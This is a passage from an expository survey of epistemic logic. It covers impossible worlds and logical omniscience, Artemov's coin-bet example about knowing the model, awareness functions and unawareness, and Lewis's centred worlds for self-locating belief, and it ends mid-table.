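For other reasoners, he suggests excluding less, perhaps only what one can disprove in a certain number of steps, or only what is obviously false. He doubts that any one of these standards is the correct one. Bjerring's *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces* (2010) starts from the idea that something is possible for an agent if she can't *easily* come to know that it is false from what she already knows. If Nina can't easily factor 8051, a model of her knowledge needs a scenario where 8051 is prime.

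### Worlds where 8051 is prime

In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, first published in 1975, Hintikka proposed worlds that look possible to the agent but are logically impossible. Rantala developed a formal version in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, some philosophers define impossible worlds as ways things could not have been, and others as worlds where the laws of logic fail.

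Bjerring and Skipper use a model of this kind in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*. Possible worlds obey the usual truth clauses. An impossible world's label lists every sentence that is true there, including complex sentences, and these don't have to obey the clauses. Suppose Nina has two accessible worlds, the actual world and an impossible world i, and i's list includes "8051 is prime" but not "8051 is composite". Then she doesn't know that 8051 is composite, because this isn't true at i.

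Knowledge is no longer closed under known implication, because i's list can include φ and φ → ψ but not ψ. Nina still knows whatever is true at every world of both kinds, but this need not include the truths of logic or arithmetic.

The model now allows too much, because any collection of truths could be someone's knowledge. For any list of true sentences, Nina's accessible worlds could be the actual world and an impossible world where exactly those sentences are true. She would then know everything on the list and nothing else. She could know that 83 and 97 are both prime without knowing that 83 is prime. The model therefore does not explain how one piece of knowledge is connected to another.

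Some logicians avoid this by making impossible worlds obey a weaker logic. Nina would then know whatever follows in the weaker logic, which is still far more than she can work out. Bjerring and Skipper add that a weaker logic would misdescribe the reasoning of a computer program that uses classical logic and fails to prove a theorem only because it runs out of time.

### One step from a contradiction

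A better model would let Nina miss difficult consequences but not obvious ones. David Lewis wrote in a letter that he could reason about subtly impossible situations but didn't understand how to distinguish them from blatantly impossible ones. Bjerring proves in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that there is no such distinction if every world is complete, meaning that for each sentence, either it or its negation is true in that world.

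To see why, suppose that i is complete. If i gives the wrong value for 80 × 97, 3 × 97 or 7760 + 291, Nina can spot the mistake. If all three are right but 83 × 97 = 8051 is false in i, she can spot that too. If 83 × 97 = 8051 is true in i, it immediately conflicts with 8051 being prime. So wherever the mistake is, she can find it in one easy step.

Bjerring's proof covers everything that one can build from basic sentences with "not" and "if … then". Suppose a world meets two conditions for all sentences A and B:

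- exactly one of A and ¬A is true there;
- A → B is true there exactly when A is not true or B is true.

Then the world is consistent. We can assign each basic sentence the truth value it has in the world, and work up from shorter sentences to longer ones to show that every sentence true in the world is true under this assignment.

So a complete but inconsistent world must break one of the conditions. If it breaks the first, both A and ¬A are true there. If it breaks the second, either A and A → B are true along with ¬B, or ¬(A → B) is true along with ¬A or B. Anyone who can apply a basic rule of logic once can derive a contradiction from any of these combinations. If we exclude every world such a person could rule out, only consistent worlds remain, and she is logically omniscient again.

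Bjerring's theorem doesn't cover incomplete worlds. In such a world, 8051 could be prime while the value of 83 × 97 is left open. But if the world settles the basic sums, Nina could easily infer the missing product from them. Bjerring thinks a competent reasoner might also rule out worlds with gaps like this, such as one where "A and B" is true but the truth of A is left open.

Bjerring and Skipper show that we can't fill the gaps by adding every easy consequence. Suppose that whenever some sentences are true in a world, everything that follows from them in one easy step is also true there. A long proof is a series of easy steps, so if its premises are true in the world, each line after them is true too, including the conclusion. For the same reason, nobody can believe every easy consequence of her beliefs without believing everything she could derive from them.

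Mark Jago accepts that people must miss some easy consequences, but argues that it is never determinate which ones. He compares this to a series of colour samples that changes gradually from red to orange, where nobody can say which sample is the last red one. Bjerring and Skipper reply by describing an agent who believes only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and can apply just one rule of logic, once. The only easy consequence of her beliefs is p₂, so if she misses one, it must be p₂.

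### Counting the steps

Bjerring and Skipper propose that a competent agent need not already believe the easy consequences of her beliefs, as long as she can infer them. They write ⟨n⟩Bφ for "the agent believes φ after some n steps of reasoning". The formula is true when φ follows, in at most n steps, from what is true at each of her accessible worlds. If she can reach p in one step and p → q in two, she can reach q in four, because combining them takes one more step.

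Nina could reach her answer by noticing that 8051 = 8100 − 49:

1. 8051 = 90² − 7².
2. So 8051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7), because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b).
3. So 8051 = 83 × 97.
4. So 8051 is composite.

If each line counts as one step, she doesn't yet believe that 8051 is composite but can come to believe it in four steps. A modeller can choose n to suit the agent. If n is 0, no inference is easy, and as n grows without limit, the agent becomes able to infer everything that follows from her beliefs.

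This describes Nina much better than the earlier proposals, but it leaves out the work of *finding* a proof. If she tries dividing 8051 by each prime in turn, she succeeds on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone who happened to try 83 first would need only one division. The operator ⟨n⟩ requires only that some short chain of reasoning exists, so the 22 failed attempts don't count.

Bjerring and Skipper test competence by whether an agent can immediately answer yes when asked about an easy consequence. Nina might pass when asked "Is 8051 equal to 83 × 97?" but fail when asked "Is 8051 composite?", although the second answer is only one step further. To predict her answers, the model would need to describe how she searches.

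### Probabilities for sentences

While she searches, Nina can still estimate how likely 8051 is to be prime. About one in nine numbers near it is prime, so she could start at 11%. The number ends in 1, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it. Its digits add up to 14, so 3 doesn't divide it either. The table shows how these checks could change her estimate, based on the proportion of primes among numbers that pass them.

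| What Nina has worked out | Probability that 8051 is prime | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 11% | 0.50 |
| 2 and 5 don't divide it | 28% | 0.85 |
| 3 doesn't divide it either | 42% | 0.98 |
| 83 divides it | 0% | 0 |

Nina's entropy nearly doubles before it falls to zero, much as the entropy rose when the lost keys weren't in the coat. But searching the coat ruled out a consistent world, which her calculations never do.

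Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the first three rows. If 8051 is composite in every world, the weights of the worlds where it is composite add up to 1. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring describe this as another form of logical omniscience.

Giving weight to impossible worlds raises difficulties like those above. Dogramaci argues in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that if we assign probabilities to whatever worlds a person finds possible, and don't require her to be certain of logical truths, the theory no longer places any requirements on her. Elliott (2019) objects in *Impossible worlds and partial belief* that most of the propositions we can construct from such worlds are in an important sense inexpressible.

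In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues assign probabilities directly to sentences and revise them every day. The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in "8051 is prime" pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.42 corresponds to a probability of 42%. A separate process proves theorems and adds some to a list each day. The traders in this market are strategies that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time, and the prices are acceptable if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

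Garrabrant and colleagues still use worlds, but only to decide whether a trader is making a profit. They value the trader's shares in every world that fits the theorems listed so far. These worlds have to obey the rules for "not", "and" and "or", but not the laws of arithmetic, so there can be a world where 8051 is prime until the listed theorems rule it out.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces acceptable prices, and prove that these prices converge. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with a price of 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every disprovable one. Prices can also reflect patterns before any proof is available. For example, suppose each sentence in a series says that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the digits are too far along for the traders to compute. If no trader can find a pattern in these digits, the prices approach 10%. If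 they stayed at 50%, a trader could get rich by selling shares in all of the sentences.

This is the kind of reasoning behind Nina's 11%, but the guarantees apply only in the long run. Acceptable prices remain acceptable however they are changed on a finite number of days, so the price of "8051 is prime" could be anything for the first thousand days. Nina therefore can't use the theory to judge whether 42% is a reasonable probability once she has added up the digits.

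## A coin bet with an overlooked condition: what the agent must know about the model

Nina didn't know whether 8051 was prime, but she was thinking about the question. People also fail to know things they have never thought about. In an example from Artemov's *Knowing the Model*, Ann bets on a coin that Bob tosses. She knows that it will land heads or tails, but not which. She has never considered another condition, Q, that the stakes are too high for her to play without insurance. Q is true however the coin lands.

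Artemov tries three Kripke models of her situation.

| Model | Worlds | What it implies about Ann and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Q left out | heads; tails | nothing |
| Q true in both worlds | heads with Q; tails with Q | she knows Q |
| Worlds without Q added | heads and tails, each with and without Q | she doesn't know whether Q is true, and knows that she doesn't |

The first model is incomplete, because we can't use it to explain why the bet is dangerous for Ann. The second is wrong, since she doesn't know Q. In the third, she is unsure whether Q is true, and Artemov points out that someone with this doubt would rush to buy insurance before playing. Ann doesn't, because she isn't considering any world where Q is false.

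According to Artemov, an agent may fail to know something because she can't rule out a world where it is false, because she is unaware of a good enough reason to accept it, or because she is unaware of the thing itself. Kripke models represent the first kind of ignorance well. Nina's ignorance was of the second kind, and Ann's is of the third.

### From knowledge to arrows and back

Artemov traces the problem to the mismatch mentioned earlier, where we draw the arrows from what an agent knows, but the truth clause for K can imply that she knows more. Here, Q is true in both of Ann's accessible worlds, so the clause implies that she knows Q, even if we assumed that she doesn't.

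To study this mismatch, Artemov labels each world with a complete list of formulas, including formulas about what agents know. The list must be consistent with S5, but it can include "Ann doesn't know Q" regardless of what is true in the other worlds. He calls a set of such worlds *fully explanatory* if, in each world, an agent knows everything that is true throughout her accessible set. These sets are exactly the Kripke models.

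With one agent and one proposition p, S5 allows only four of these worlds:

| World | Is p true? | What the agent knows about p | Accessible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | that it is true | A |
| B | yes | not whether it is true | B, C |
| C | no | not whether it is true | B, C |
| D | no | that it is false | D |

The four worlds form 15 non-empty sets. In B, p is true but the agent doesn't know it. The truth clause allows this only if the set also contains C, where p is false. For the same reason, a set that contains C must also contain B. A and D can each be included without any other world. So a set is a Kripke model exactly when it contains both B and C or neither. Seven sets meet this condition: {A}, {D}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {A, B, C}, {B, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}.

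One of the eight is {A, B}, which contains every world where p is true. These worlds don't form a Kripke model, though a modeller who is sure of p might well want to keep exactly them. Artemov proves that all the worlds where certain assumptions are true form a Kripke model if and only if the assumptions imply that they are common knowledge. The assumption p fails this condition because it doesn't imply that anyone knows p. The assumption Kp meets it, since Kp implies by positive introspection that the agent knows Kp, and the resulting Kripke model is {A}.

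Artemov therefore interprets full explanatoriness as common knowledge of the model. If Ann knows which worlds are accessible to her and what is true in each, she can see that Q is true in all of them and conclude that Q. She can't reason this way in the bet, because she knows that the coin shows heads in one world and tails in the other but doesn't know that Q is true in both.

This interpretation is informal and doesn't cover every case. Artemov notes that the set of *all* consistent worlds is fully explanatory for a reason other than the agent's knowledge of the model. The set contains so many worlds that whenever an agent doesn't know something, it is false in some accessible world, which makes the truth clause correct.

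### Adding worlds and taking them away

Artemov's remedy, which he calls scaffolding, uses the third model as a temporary structure:

1. Start with the four worlds, with and without Q, and let Ann be unable to rule out any of them.
2. Work out which formulas are true in the two worlds with Q. One of them is ¬KQ, because Ann can't rule out the worlds without Q.
3. Write all these formulas into the labels of the two worlds.
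4. Delete the worlds without Q, but keep the labels.

Q is true in both remaining worlds, but Ann doesn't know it in either. Artemov proves that every set of his worlds is part of some Kripke model, so we can build every such set this way, although even a single world may require an infinite Kripke model.

The method also works with a second agent. Suppose Bob knows Q but not how the coin lands. In the four-world model, he has no arrows between worlds with Q and worlds without it. After the deletion, Ann and Bob have the same two accessible worlds, even though he knows Q and she doesn't. A Kripke model can't represent this, because agents with the same accessible worlds know the same things.

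However, the labels also imply that Ann knows she doesn't know Q, even though she has never thought of Q. She knew this in the four-world model, so K¬KQ is on both lists. Every other formula about her knowledge also has the same truth value as before, so if we read her doubts off the labels, she should still rush to buy insurance. The remedy removes the worlds she isn't considering, but it doesn't make her unaware of Q. Artemov uses S5 by default and says that similar points apply to other logics, so a modeller could try a logic without negative introspection.

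### Does a full description make the model common knowledge?

Economists have long argued about whether the agents in a model must know the model. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls it an implicit assumption that all agents know the set of states and everyone's partition. Aumann, who introduced partition models to economics in 1976, wrote that assuming common knowledge of the partitions "constitutes no loss of generality".

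Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, sets out Aumann's two arguments. The first is that a world should be a full description of everything relevant, including what information each person has. If Ann isn't sure in some world which of two partitions Bob has, the description of that world is incomplete, and we should split it into two worlds, one for each partition, which Ann can't tell apart. We go on splitting until no such doubts are left. Everyone then knows the partitions, because of the way we built the model.

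Moscati objects that the splitting may never finish. Even with two agents and a single yes-or-no fact, a model that covers all their possible uncertainty about each other needs as many worlds as there are real numbers.

The argument also doesn't apply to Ann. We split a world when an agent is in doubt, and she has no doubts about Q. If we add worlds without Q anyway, we get the third model, which gives her a doubt she doesn't have.

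Aumann's later argument starts, as Artemov's work does, from worlds that are complete lists of formulas. Two worlds belong to the same group in Bob's partition if he knows the same formulas in both. To "know" Bob's partition, Ann only has to know what "Bob knows" means, and without that she couldn't even consider sentences about his knowledge. Moscati replies that this kind of knowledge is too weak to be much use in a game. If Ann understands what it would mean for Bob to know that it will snow tomorrow, but has no idea whether he knows it, she can't predict what he will do.

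In *How canonical is the canonical model?*, Heifetz accepts what Aumann says about meaning but denies that it determines the partitions. His counterexample has two agents, a and b, and one proposition. Each world gives each agent an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The first digit of a's sequence is 1 if she knows whether the proposition is true. Her second digit is 1 if she knows b's first digit, her third is 1 if she knows b's second, and so on. The digits of b's sequence record what he knows in the same way.

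Suppose a can't see infinitely many of b's digits in some world, and we tell her whether those digits eventually stop changing. What she learns splits her accessible set in two. But the truth of any formula depends on only finitely many digits, and any finite number of digits is compatible with either answer. So every formula keeps its truth value in every world, and the lists fit her new partition as well as her old one. Heifetz shows that the same lists fit more pairs of partitions than there are real numbers. It is therefore a real assumption that everyone knows which pair is right. He adds that the problem doesn't arise for models where agents have probabilities, because their probabilities for the finite levels determine the rest.

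Moscati rejects Aumann's arguments but defends his conclusion. In his example, a number from 1 to 6 comes up. Ann can't tell 1 from 2. Bob can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5, so he knows that the number is at most 4 exactly when it is 1, 2 or 3. If the number is 1, Ann knows that it is at most 3. But "the number is at most 3" is true in the same worlds as "Bob knows that the number is at most 4", so by the truth clause she knows the second as well, whether or not anyone has told her about Bob's partition. Moscati concludes that common knowledge of the partitions is not an additional assumption of the model. He admits that K is then quite unlike ordinary knowledge, and suggests that the answer may change in models with unawareness.

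Moscati and Artemov seem to agree that the truth clause gives Ann knowledge about Bob whether or not she has any way of getting it. Moscati takes this to mean that the model needs no further assumption, but Artemov takes it to mean that we have already made one if we use the model to describe a real person. Artemov's way of putting it is more helpful to someone choosing a model, because it shows when a Kripke model will go wrong.

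Recent work in economics hasn't settled the matter. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) objects that Aumann asserts common knowledge of partitions without proving it. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) uses a model in which agents need not know which possibilities the others have in mind, but it still assumes common knowledge at a higher level, of the family of sets from which each agent's possibilities come.

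### When an assumption holds in every world

Whatever a modeller makes true in every world is automatically common knowledge, and this can change the results. For example, Aumann's theorem about disagreement concerns people who start with the same probabilities and revise them correctly, but the proof assumes that they revise correctly in every world of the model, so it is also common knowledge that they do.

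*Uncommon Knowledge* shows what happens if two agents revise their probabilities correctly only in the actual world. There are six equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 6. Arnheim can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4, 5, 6}, and Diotima can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4, 5, 6}. Arnheim always gives a probability of 1/3 to the proposition that the actual world is 1 or 6. Diotima correctly gives it 1/2 in worlds 1 and 2, but in the other four she mistakenly gives it 1/2 instead of 1/4.

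Suppose world 1 is actual. Both agents started with the same probabilities, and both have revised them correctly. Yet they have common knowledge that his probability is 1/3 and hers is 1/2. They can disagree in this way because it isn't common knowledge that Diotima revises correctly.

### Why plain sets of worlds exclude unawareness

In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the difficulty with Ann's bet is a general one. They proposed three principles about being unaware of something:

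- If Ann is unaware of Q, she doesn't know Q, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- Ann never knows that she is unaware of Q.
- If Ann is unaware of Q, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it.

Each principle is plausible, and all three are meant to hold for any proposition in place of Q. But if Ann is unaware of something in some world of a Kripke model, the three principles can't all be true in every world of that model. Let U stand for "Ann is unaware of Q", and suppose that U is true in some world.

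1. By the third principle, she is unaware of U in that world.
2. By the first principle, applied to U, she doesn't know that she doesn't know U.
3. By the second principle, "Ann doesn't know U" is true in every world.
4. An agent in a Kripke model knows whatever is true in every world, so Ann knows that she doesn't know U. This contradicts step 2.

The proof doesn't use the arrows, so redrawing them won't help. Giving up the rule used in step 4 isn't enough either. Dekel and his colleagues show that if an agent still knows whatever follows from each thing she knows, but is unaware of anything, then she knows nothing at all.

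In *Knowing that you do not know everything*, Rathke (2026) gives up the same rule and proves that an agent can never know whether she knows everything. This result is too narrow to cover people in Ann's position, because "knowing everything" in Rathke's system means knowing the proposition that is true in every world. That proposition follows from every other, so an agent who doesn't know it knows nothing. Ann knows that she is betting on a coin, so she already "knows everything" in this sense.

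Peter Fritz and Harvey Lederman, in a chapter of *Uncommon Knowledge*, attribute the problem to the principles, not to the use of possible worlds. If the third principle is true in every world, then Ann knows it, so she knows something about her own unawareness of Q. Someone unaware of Q shouldn't know that. Fritz and Lederman therefore require the principles to hold only in the actual world. Step 3 then fails, and they give a three-world model in which an agent is unaware of something.

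This avoids the contradiction, but Steps 1 and 2 still apply in the actual world, so there must be an accessible world where Ann *knows* that she is unaware of Q. It is hard to say what such a world would be like, or why Ann herself should be unable to rule it out.

### Awareness functions

Most logicians who study unawareness have followed Fagin and Halpern, who in 1987 added an *awareness function* to Kripke models. This function gives each agent, in each world, a set of formulas that she is aware of. Fagin and Halpern call knowledge in the usual sense *implicit*. An agent has *explicit* knowledge of a formula if she knows it implicitly and is aware of it. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) illustrates the difference with a woman reading a cookbook. She knows what colour her phone is, but she isn't thinking about it until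 someone asks.

We can now model Ann in two ways, which differ in how she would react if someone mentioned the stakes. In the model with two worlds, both labelled Q, she knows Q implicitly but not explicitly. This model is right if the remark would make her realise immediately that she needs insurance. In the model with four worlds, she doesn't know Q even implicitly, and the remark would leave her in doubt. Artemov's story sounds more like the second case. The extra worlds are acceptable there because they represent possibilities Ann couldn't rule out if she thought of Q, not possibilities she has in mind now.

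In both models, she doesn't explicitly know that she doesn't know Q, because this formula contains Q. Awareness functions therefore avoid the flaw in Artemov's scaffolding. They also block step 4 of the proof above, since an agent can be unaware of a formula that is true in every world.

So explicit knowledge depends on more than the set of worlds where a formula is true. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, reach a similar conclusion about ignorance with an example adapted from Stalnaker. William III of England knew whether his country could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. The sentence "England can avoid a war with France, and it either can or can't avoid a nuclear war with France" is true in exactly the same worlds as "England can avoid a war with France", but William couldn't have considered the longer sentence. In Kubyshkina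 and Petrolo's logic, someone is ignorant whether a sentence is true if she can't grasp its topic or can't rule out either answer.

Fagin and Halpern allow any formulas in the awareness set. Many later authors, including Kubono and Tojo, require that an agent be aware of a formula exactly when she is aware of every basic proposition in it. Awareness then depends on which subjects she has in mind, which separates Ann's problem from Nina's. She explicitly knows every logical truth about those subjects, however difficult. Kubono and Tojo accept this, and set aside the case of a chess player who knows the rules but misses a checkmate, because her problem is the size of the search.

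An awareness function describes Ann from the outside. To show the situation as she sees it, Belardinelli and Rendsvig (2020), in *Awareness Logic*, simplify an earlier model by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. They make a copy of the Kripke model for every smaller vocabulary, and for each agent, a map sends each world to its copy in the vocabulary that the agent is aware of. In Ann's case, the full model has four worlds, and the map sends them to a copy whose labels mention only the coin. Merging the worlds that are now bisimilar gives Artemov's first model. That model correctly represents what Ann has in mind, and its only fault is that it omits the rest of the situation.

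With several agents, the maps can also represent one agent's uncertainty about what another is aware of. In Belardinelli and Rendsvig's example, the owner of a firm is negotiating with a buyer over a price that depends partly on whether there will be a lawsuit. The owner can't tell whether the buyer has thought of a lawsuit.

### A geometry exam

Kubono and Tojo's main example shows that explicit knowledge, as Fagin and Halpern define it, can still be too generous. Two students, whom we can call Mia and Tom, have to answer the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" The last step of the proof combines three facts about a triangle DAC:

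- The sides DA and DC are equal.
- The angles at A and C add up to 60 degrees.
- Angles opposite equal sides are equal.

The angles at A and C are therefore 30 degrees each, and x is one of them. To get the second fact, a student has to remember that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. Mia has this theorem in mind. Tom learned it too, but he doesn't think of it during the exam, so he is unaware of the second fact.

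Both students can see the diagram and have learned all the theorems, so they implicitly know each fact in the proof. Implicit knowledge includes everything that follows from it, so both also implicitly know that x is 30 degrees. Tom is aware of this proposition because the question contains it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, he therefore explicitly knows the answer, although he cannot work it out. The definition requires him to be aware of the conclusion, but not of the steps that lead to it.

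Tom's unawareness may also affect what he thinks Mia knows. *Unawareness of Theorems* presents a model in which an agent who is unaware of a theorem can misjudge what others know, so two agents may disagree about whether a third knows something.

Kubono and Tojo repair the definition by adding a second way for worlds to be indistinguishable. Two worlds are *awareness-indistinguishable* for an agent if she is aware of the same propositions in both, and these propositions have the same truth values in both. The worlds then differ only in things she isn't aware of. An agent now explicitly knows a formula if she is aware of it and it is true in every world she can reach by any chain of ordinary arrows and links between awareness-indistinguishable worlds.

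Their model of the exam has three worlds. The other two facts about the triangle are true in all of them.

| World | Do the angles add up to 60 degrees? | Is x 30 degrees? | Ordinary accessible worlds, for both students |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | yes | yes | w |
| v | no | yes | v, u |
| u | no | no | v, u |

Mia is aware of everything in the table, so she can't reach any other world from w, and she explicitly knows that x is 30 degrees. For Tom, w and v differ only in the sum of the angles, which he is unaware of, so a link of the new kind connects them. From v, an ordinary arrow leads to u, where x is not 30 degrees. He therefore doesn't explicitly know the answer, which is the result we wanted.

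The world v is geometrically impossible. In it, the angles at A and C are equal and x, which is one of them, is 30 degrees, but the two angles don't add up to 60. Kubono and Tojo can include v because they treat the mathematical facts as basic propositions, with no laws connecting them. The same treatment would have allowed a world where 8051 is prime, and it has the same drawback here. If we required every world to obey the laws of geometry, v would disappear, and Tom would explicitly know the answer again.

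The new links can also remove knowledge that an agent clearly has. In world u of the weather model, the message arrived and agent 1 knows that it is sunny. But u has the same label as s, where the message got lost, so the two worlds are awareness-indistinguishable even though he is aware of the only proposition in the vocabulary. From s he can't rule out t, where it isn't sunny, so by the new definition he doesn't explicitly know in u that it is sunny.

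Kubono and Tojo describe Kripke models as giving every world a different label, and their repair depends on this. We could meet this condition here by adding "the message arrived" to the vocabulary. Agent 1 would then explicitly know that it is sunny, but only while he was aware of the message. This seems too strict, since people often remember a fact long after forgetting how they learned it.

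## Two gods in one world: not knowing who one is

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes two gods who live in the same world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that perhaps they see every part of their world equally well, so neither can tell where he is looking from.

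Let's call the god on the tallest mountain Tal and the other one Col. A standard model has a single world, w, which is accessible to both. Each god therefore has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of uncertainty, and by the truth clause he knows everything that is true at w. Both know, for example, that Tal lives on the tallest mountain. But Tal doesn't know that *he* lives there, and the model can't represent this ignorance.

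Adding "I live on the tallest mountain" to the vocabulary doesn't help, because the sentence has no single truth value at w. It is true if Tal says it and false if Col does.

### Worlds with a centre

The usual solution is to replace worlds with *centred worlds*, which are pairs (w, a) of a world w and an individual a in it. The gods' world w gives two such pairs, (w, Tal) and (w, Col), and neither god can rule out either one.

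| Centred world | "Tal lives on the tallest mountain" | "I live on the tallest mountain" | Centred worlds he cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, Tal) | true | true | (w, Tal), (w, Col) |
| (w, Col) | true | false | (w, Tal), (w, Col) |

The valuation now assigns to each basic proposition a set of centred worlds. If t is "I live on the tallest mountain", then V(t) = {(w, Tal)}. The truth clause for K is the same except that the arrows link centred worlds. Each god has one bit of uncertainty, and the frame is the same as for the coin under the cup, with two points and four arrows, so Kt is false at both points. We need only one relation for both gods, because the centre of each point is the god whose knowledge we are describing there.

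The change to the labels is essential because, if they recorded only ordinary facts about w, the two centred worlds would be duplicates, and merging them would give back the one-world model. We also have to mark a centred world as actual, not just a world. We mark (w, Tal) to describe Tal's situation and (w, Col) to describe Col's.

If Tal finds out who he is, the arrow from (w, Tal) to (w, Col) disappears, so he is less uncertain even though he has not ruled out any world.

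### Lost in a library, awake at night

Lewis borrows a more ordinary example from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the library at Stanford. He reads his own biography and a detailed description of the library, and he can rule out more worlds with every page. But he doesn't learn from the books that he is Lingens or which aisle he is standing in.

In Lewis's extension of the story, a second amnesiac is lost in the Widener library. Lingens has worked out that he is one of the two men. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener. A world where both men go down is good for the man at Stanford and bad for the man at Widener, so Lingens can't decide what to do by asking which worlds he wants to be actual. He has to compare different positions within the same world.

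Sometimes the centre must also include a time. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows he lies awake all through a particular night, but not what time it is now. If the night lasts eight hours, he can't rule out any of eight centred worlds, which have the same world and person but different hours. He therefore has three bits of uncertainty about his position in a single world.

Adding times to centred worlds complicates the account of learning. In another of Perry's examples, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), a professor has a meeting at noon. At 11:30 he knows that it isn't noon yet. At noon he has to give up this belief, although it was never mistaken. Removing centred worlds can't produce this change, because at 11:30 he correctly ruled out the ones he needs at noon. The standard rule for updating probabilities fails too, since it never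 lowers a probability of 1. *Self-Locating Beliefs* reports general agreement that the rule needs amending or supplementing.

### Believing a property

Lewis concludes that to believe something is always to ascribe a property to oneself. On the standard view, what someone believes is instead a proposition, understood as a set of worlds. For Lewis, someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Every proposition corresponds to a property of this kind, which either all the inhabitants of a world have or none do. Tal has the property of living on the tallest mountain and Col lacks it, so it corresponds to no proposition. It corresponds to a set of centred worlds, which in this model is {(w, Tal)}.

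Lewis gives a second argument based on another of Perry's characters, the mad Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume. Hume also believed that he was Hume, and the two men's heads may be in exactly the same state. Lewis concludes that they believe the same thing. But Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, although they live in the same world, where a proposition can't be true for one and false for the other. So the object of their shared belief can't be a proposition, but it can be the property of being Hume, which only Hume has.

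Perry keeps ordinary propositions and distinguishes what someone believes from the mental state through which he believes it. Hume and Heimson are in the same state but believe different propositions because they are different people. Lewis is sure this works as well as his own account but thinks it is needlessly complicated.

### Could a second world do the job?

Some philosophers, called haecceitists, hold that two worlds can be exactly alike in every quality and differ only in which individual is which. They could add a world v where the gods have traded places, so that Tal lives on the coldest mountain. If Tal can't rule out v, he doesn't know the ordinary proposition that Tal lives on the tallest mountain.

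Lewis replies that we can suppose Tal knows that his world is w and not v. For all he knows, he might still be living on either of two mountains in w. He does know the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain". But if Col said the same words, they would express a different proposition, which Tal knows to be false. Tal doesn't know which of the two propositions his own words express.

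Stalnaker thinks nobody could be in Tal's position. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* (Ball 2019) sets out Stalnaker's view formally. He uses centred worlds to describe an agent's state of belief, but the agent still believes ordinary propositions. To ensure this, he requires that an agent never have arrows to two centres in the same world. Anyone who is unsure who he is must then also be unsure which world is actual. Tal has an arrow from (w, Tal) to itself, so he can't also have one to (w, Col), and the case of the two gods is impossible on his view.

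Lingens's ignorance is still possible. In Ball's model, he can't tell whether he is Lingens in the actual world or Perry in another world, x. In the actual world Lingens is hungry, but in x only Perry is hungry. "I am hungry" is true at both centred worlds, so Lingens knows that he is hungry. He doesn't know that *Lingens* is hungry, because that is false in x.

Stalnaker keeps ordinary propositions partly because people need to be able to share what they believe. If Lingens tells a librarian "I am hungry", she doesn't come to believe that she herself is hungry, as she would if she simply took over the property he ascribes to himself. Some of Lewis's defenders answer that Lingens communicates an ordinary proposition, which he and the librarian each connect to their own beliefs about who they are. Ball doesn't regard the objection as decisive, but he finds it plausible that the gods are impossible.

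For real people, Stalnaker's restriction seems to do little harm. If the insomniac hears a car pass, he can't tell whether it passed at two or at four, and these possibilities are different worlds. The restriction matters only when nothing, not even the person's own experience, distinguishes one position from another.

Ball finds that negative introspection can fail when the language contains names, even though the accessibility relation is an equivalence relation. Lingens doesn't know that Lingens isn't hungry, because in the actual world Lingens is hungry. But he can't rule out being Perry in x, and in x Lingens knows that Lingens isn't hungry. So he doesn't know that Lingens doesn't know this. Negative introspection holds again if "I" is the only term for a person in the language. Stalnaker's restriction only excludes models, so Lewis can use the same model, and the problem doesn't favour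 either of them.

### A logic of agents in worlds

Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, also attach labels to agent–world pairs, though they mainly study what agents know about one another's presence. In their logic, a formula is true or false of an agent in a world, and the model specifies which agents are present in each world.

In their main example, a woman leaving a museum sees a parked car. She has also received a message that her self-driving taxi is nearby. She can't tell these two worlds apart:

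| World | The car she sees | A second car around the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | an unmarked police car | her taxi |
| Alternative | her taxi | absent |

The label for "is a taxi" therefore contains the second car in the actual world and the first car in the alternative. The woman is aware of the first car as an object, because it is in both worlds. She isn't aware of the second car in this way, but she knows that there is a taxi nearby, because each world contains one.

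In this logic, an agent's arrows connect only worlds where she is present, so she can't doubt her own existence. More importantly for the gods, K keeps the agent fixed, so an agent knows φ about herself if φ is true of *her* in every world she can't rule out. If w is the only world, Tal lives on the tallest mountain in all his accessible worlds, so the logic implies that he knows he lives there. The labels distinguish Tal from Col, but no arrow can lead from one to the other.

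The logic can represent Tal's ignorance only if we add the haecceitist's world v. The logic suits the haecceitist approach because Naumov and Pavlova assume that the same agent can appear in several worlds and take as given who is who. Lewis instead thinks each person lives in only one world, though similar people in other worlds may stand in for that person.

The three approaches therefore differ over where Tal's arrows may lead:

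| Approach | Possible arrows from (w, Tal) | Can Tal know that w is actual but not who he is? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | to any centred worlds | yes |
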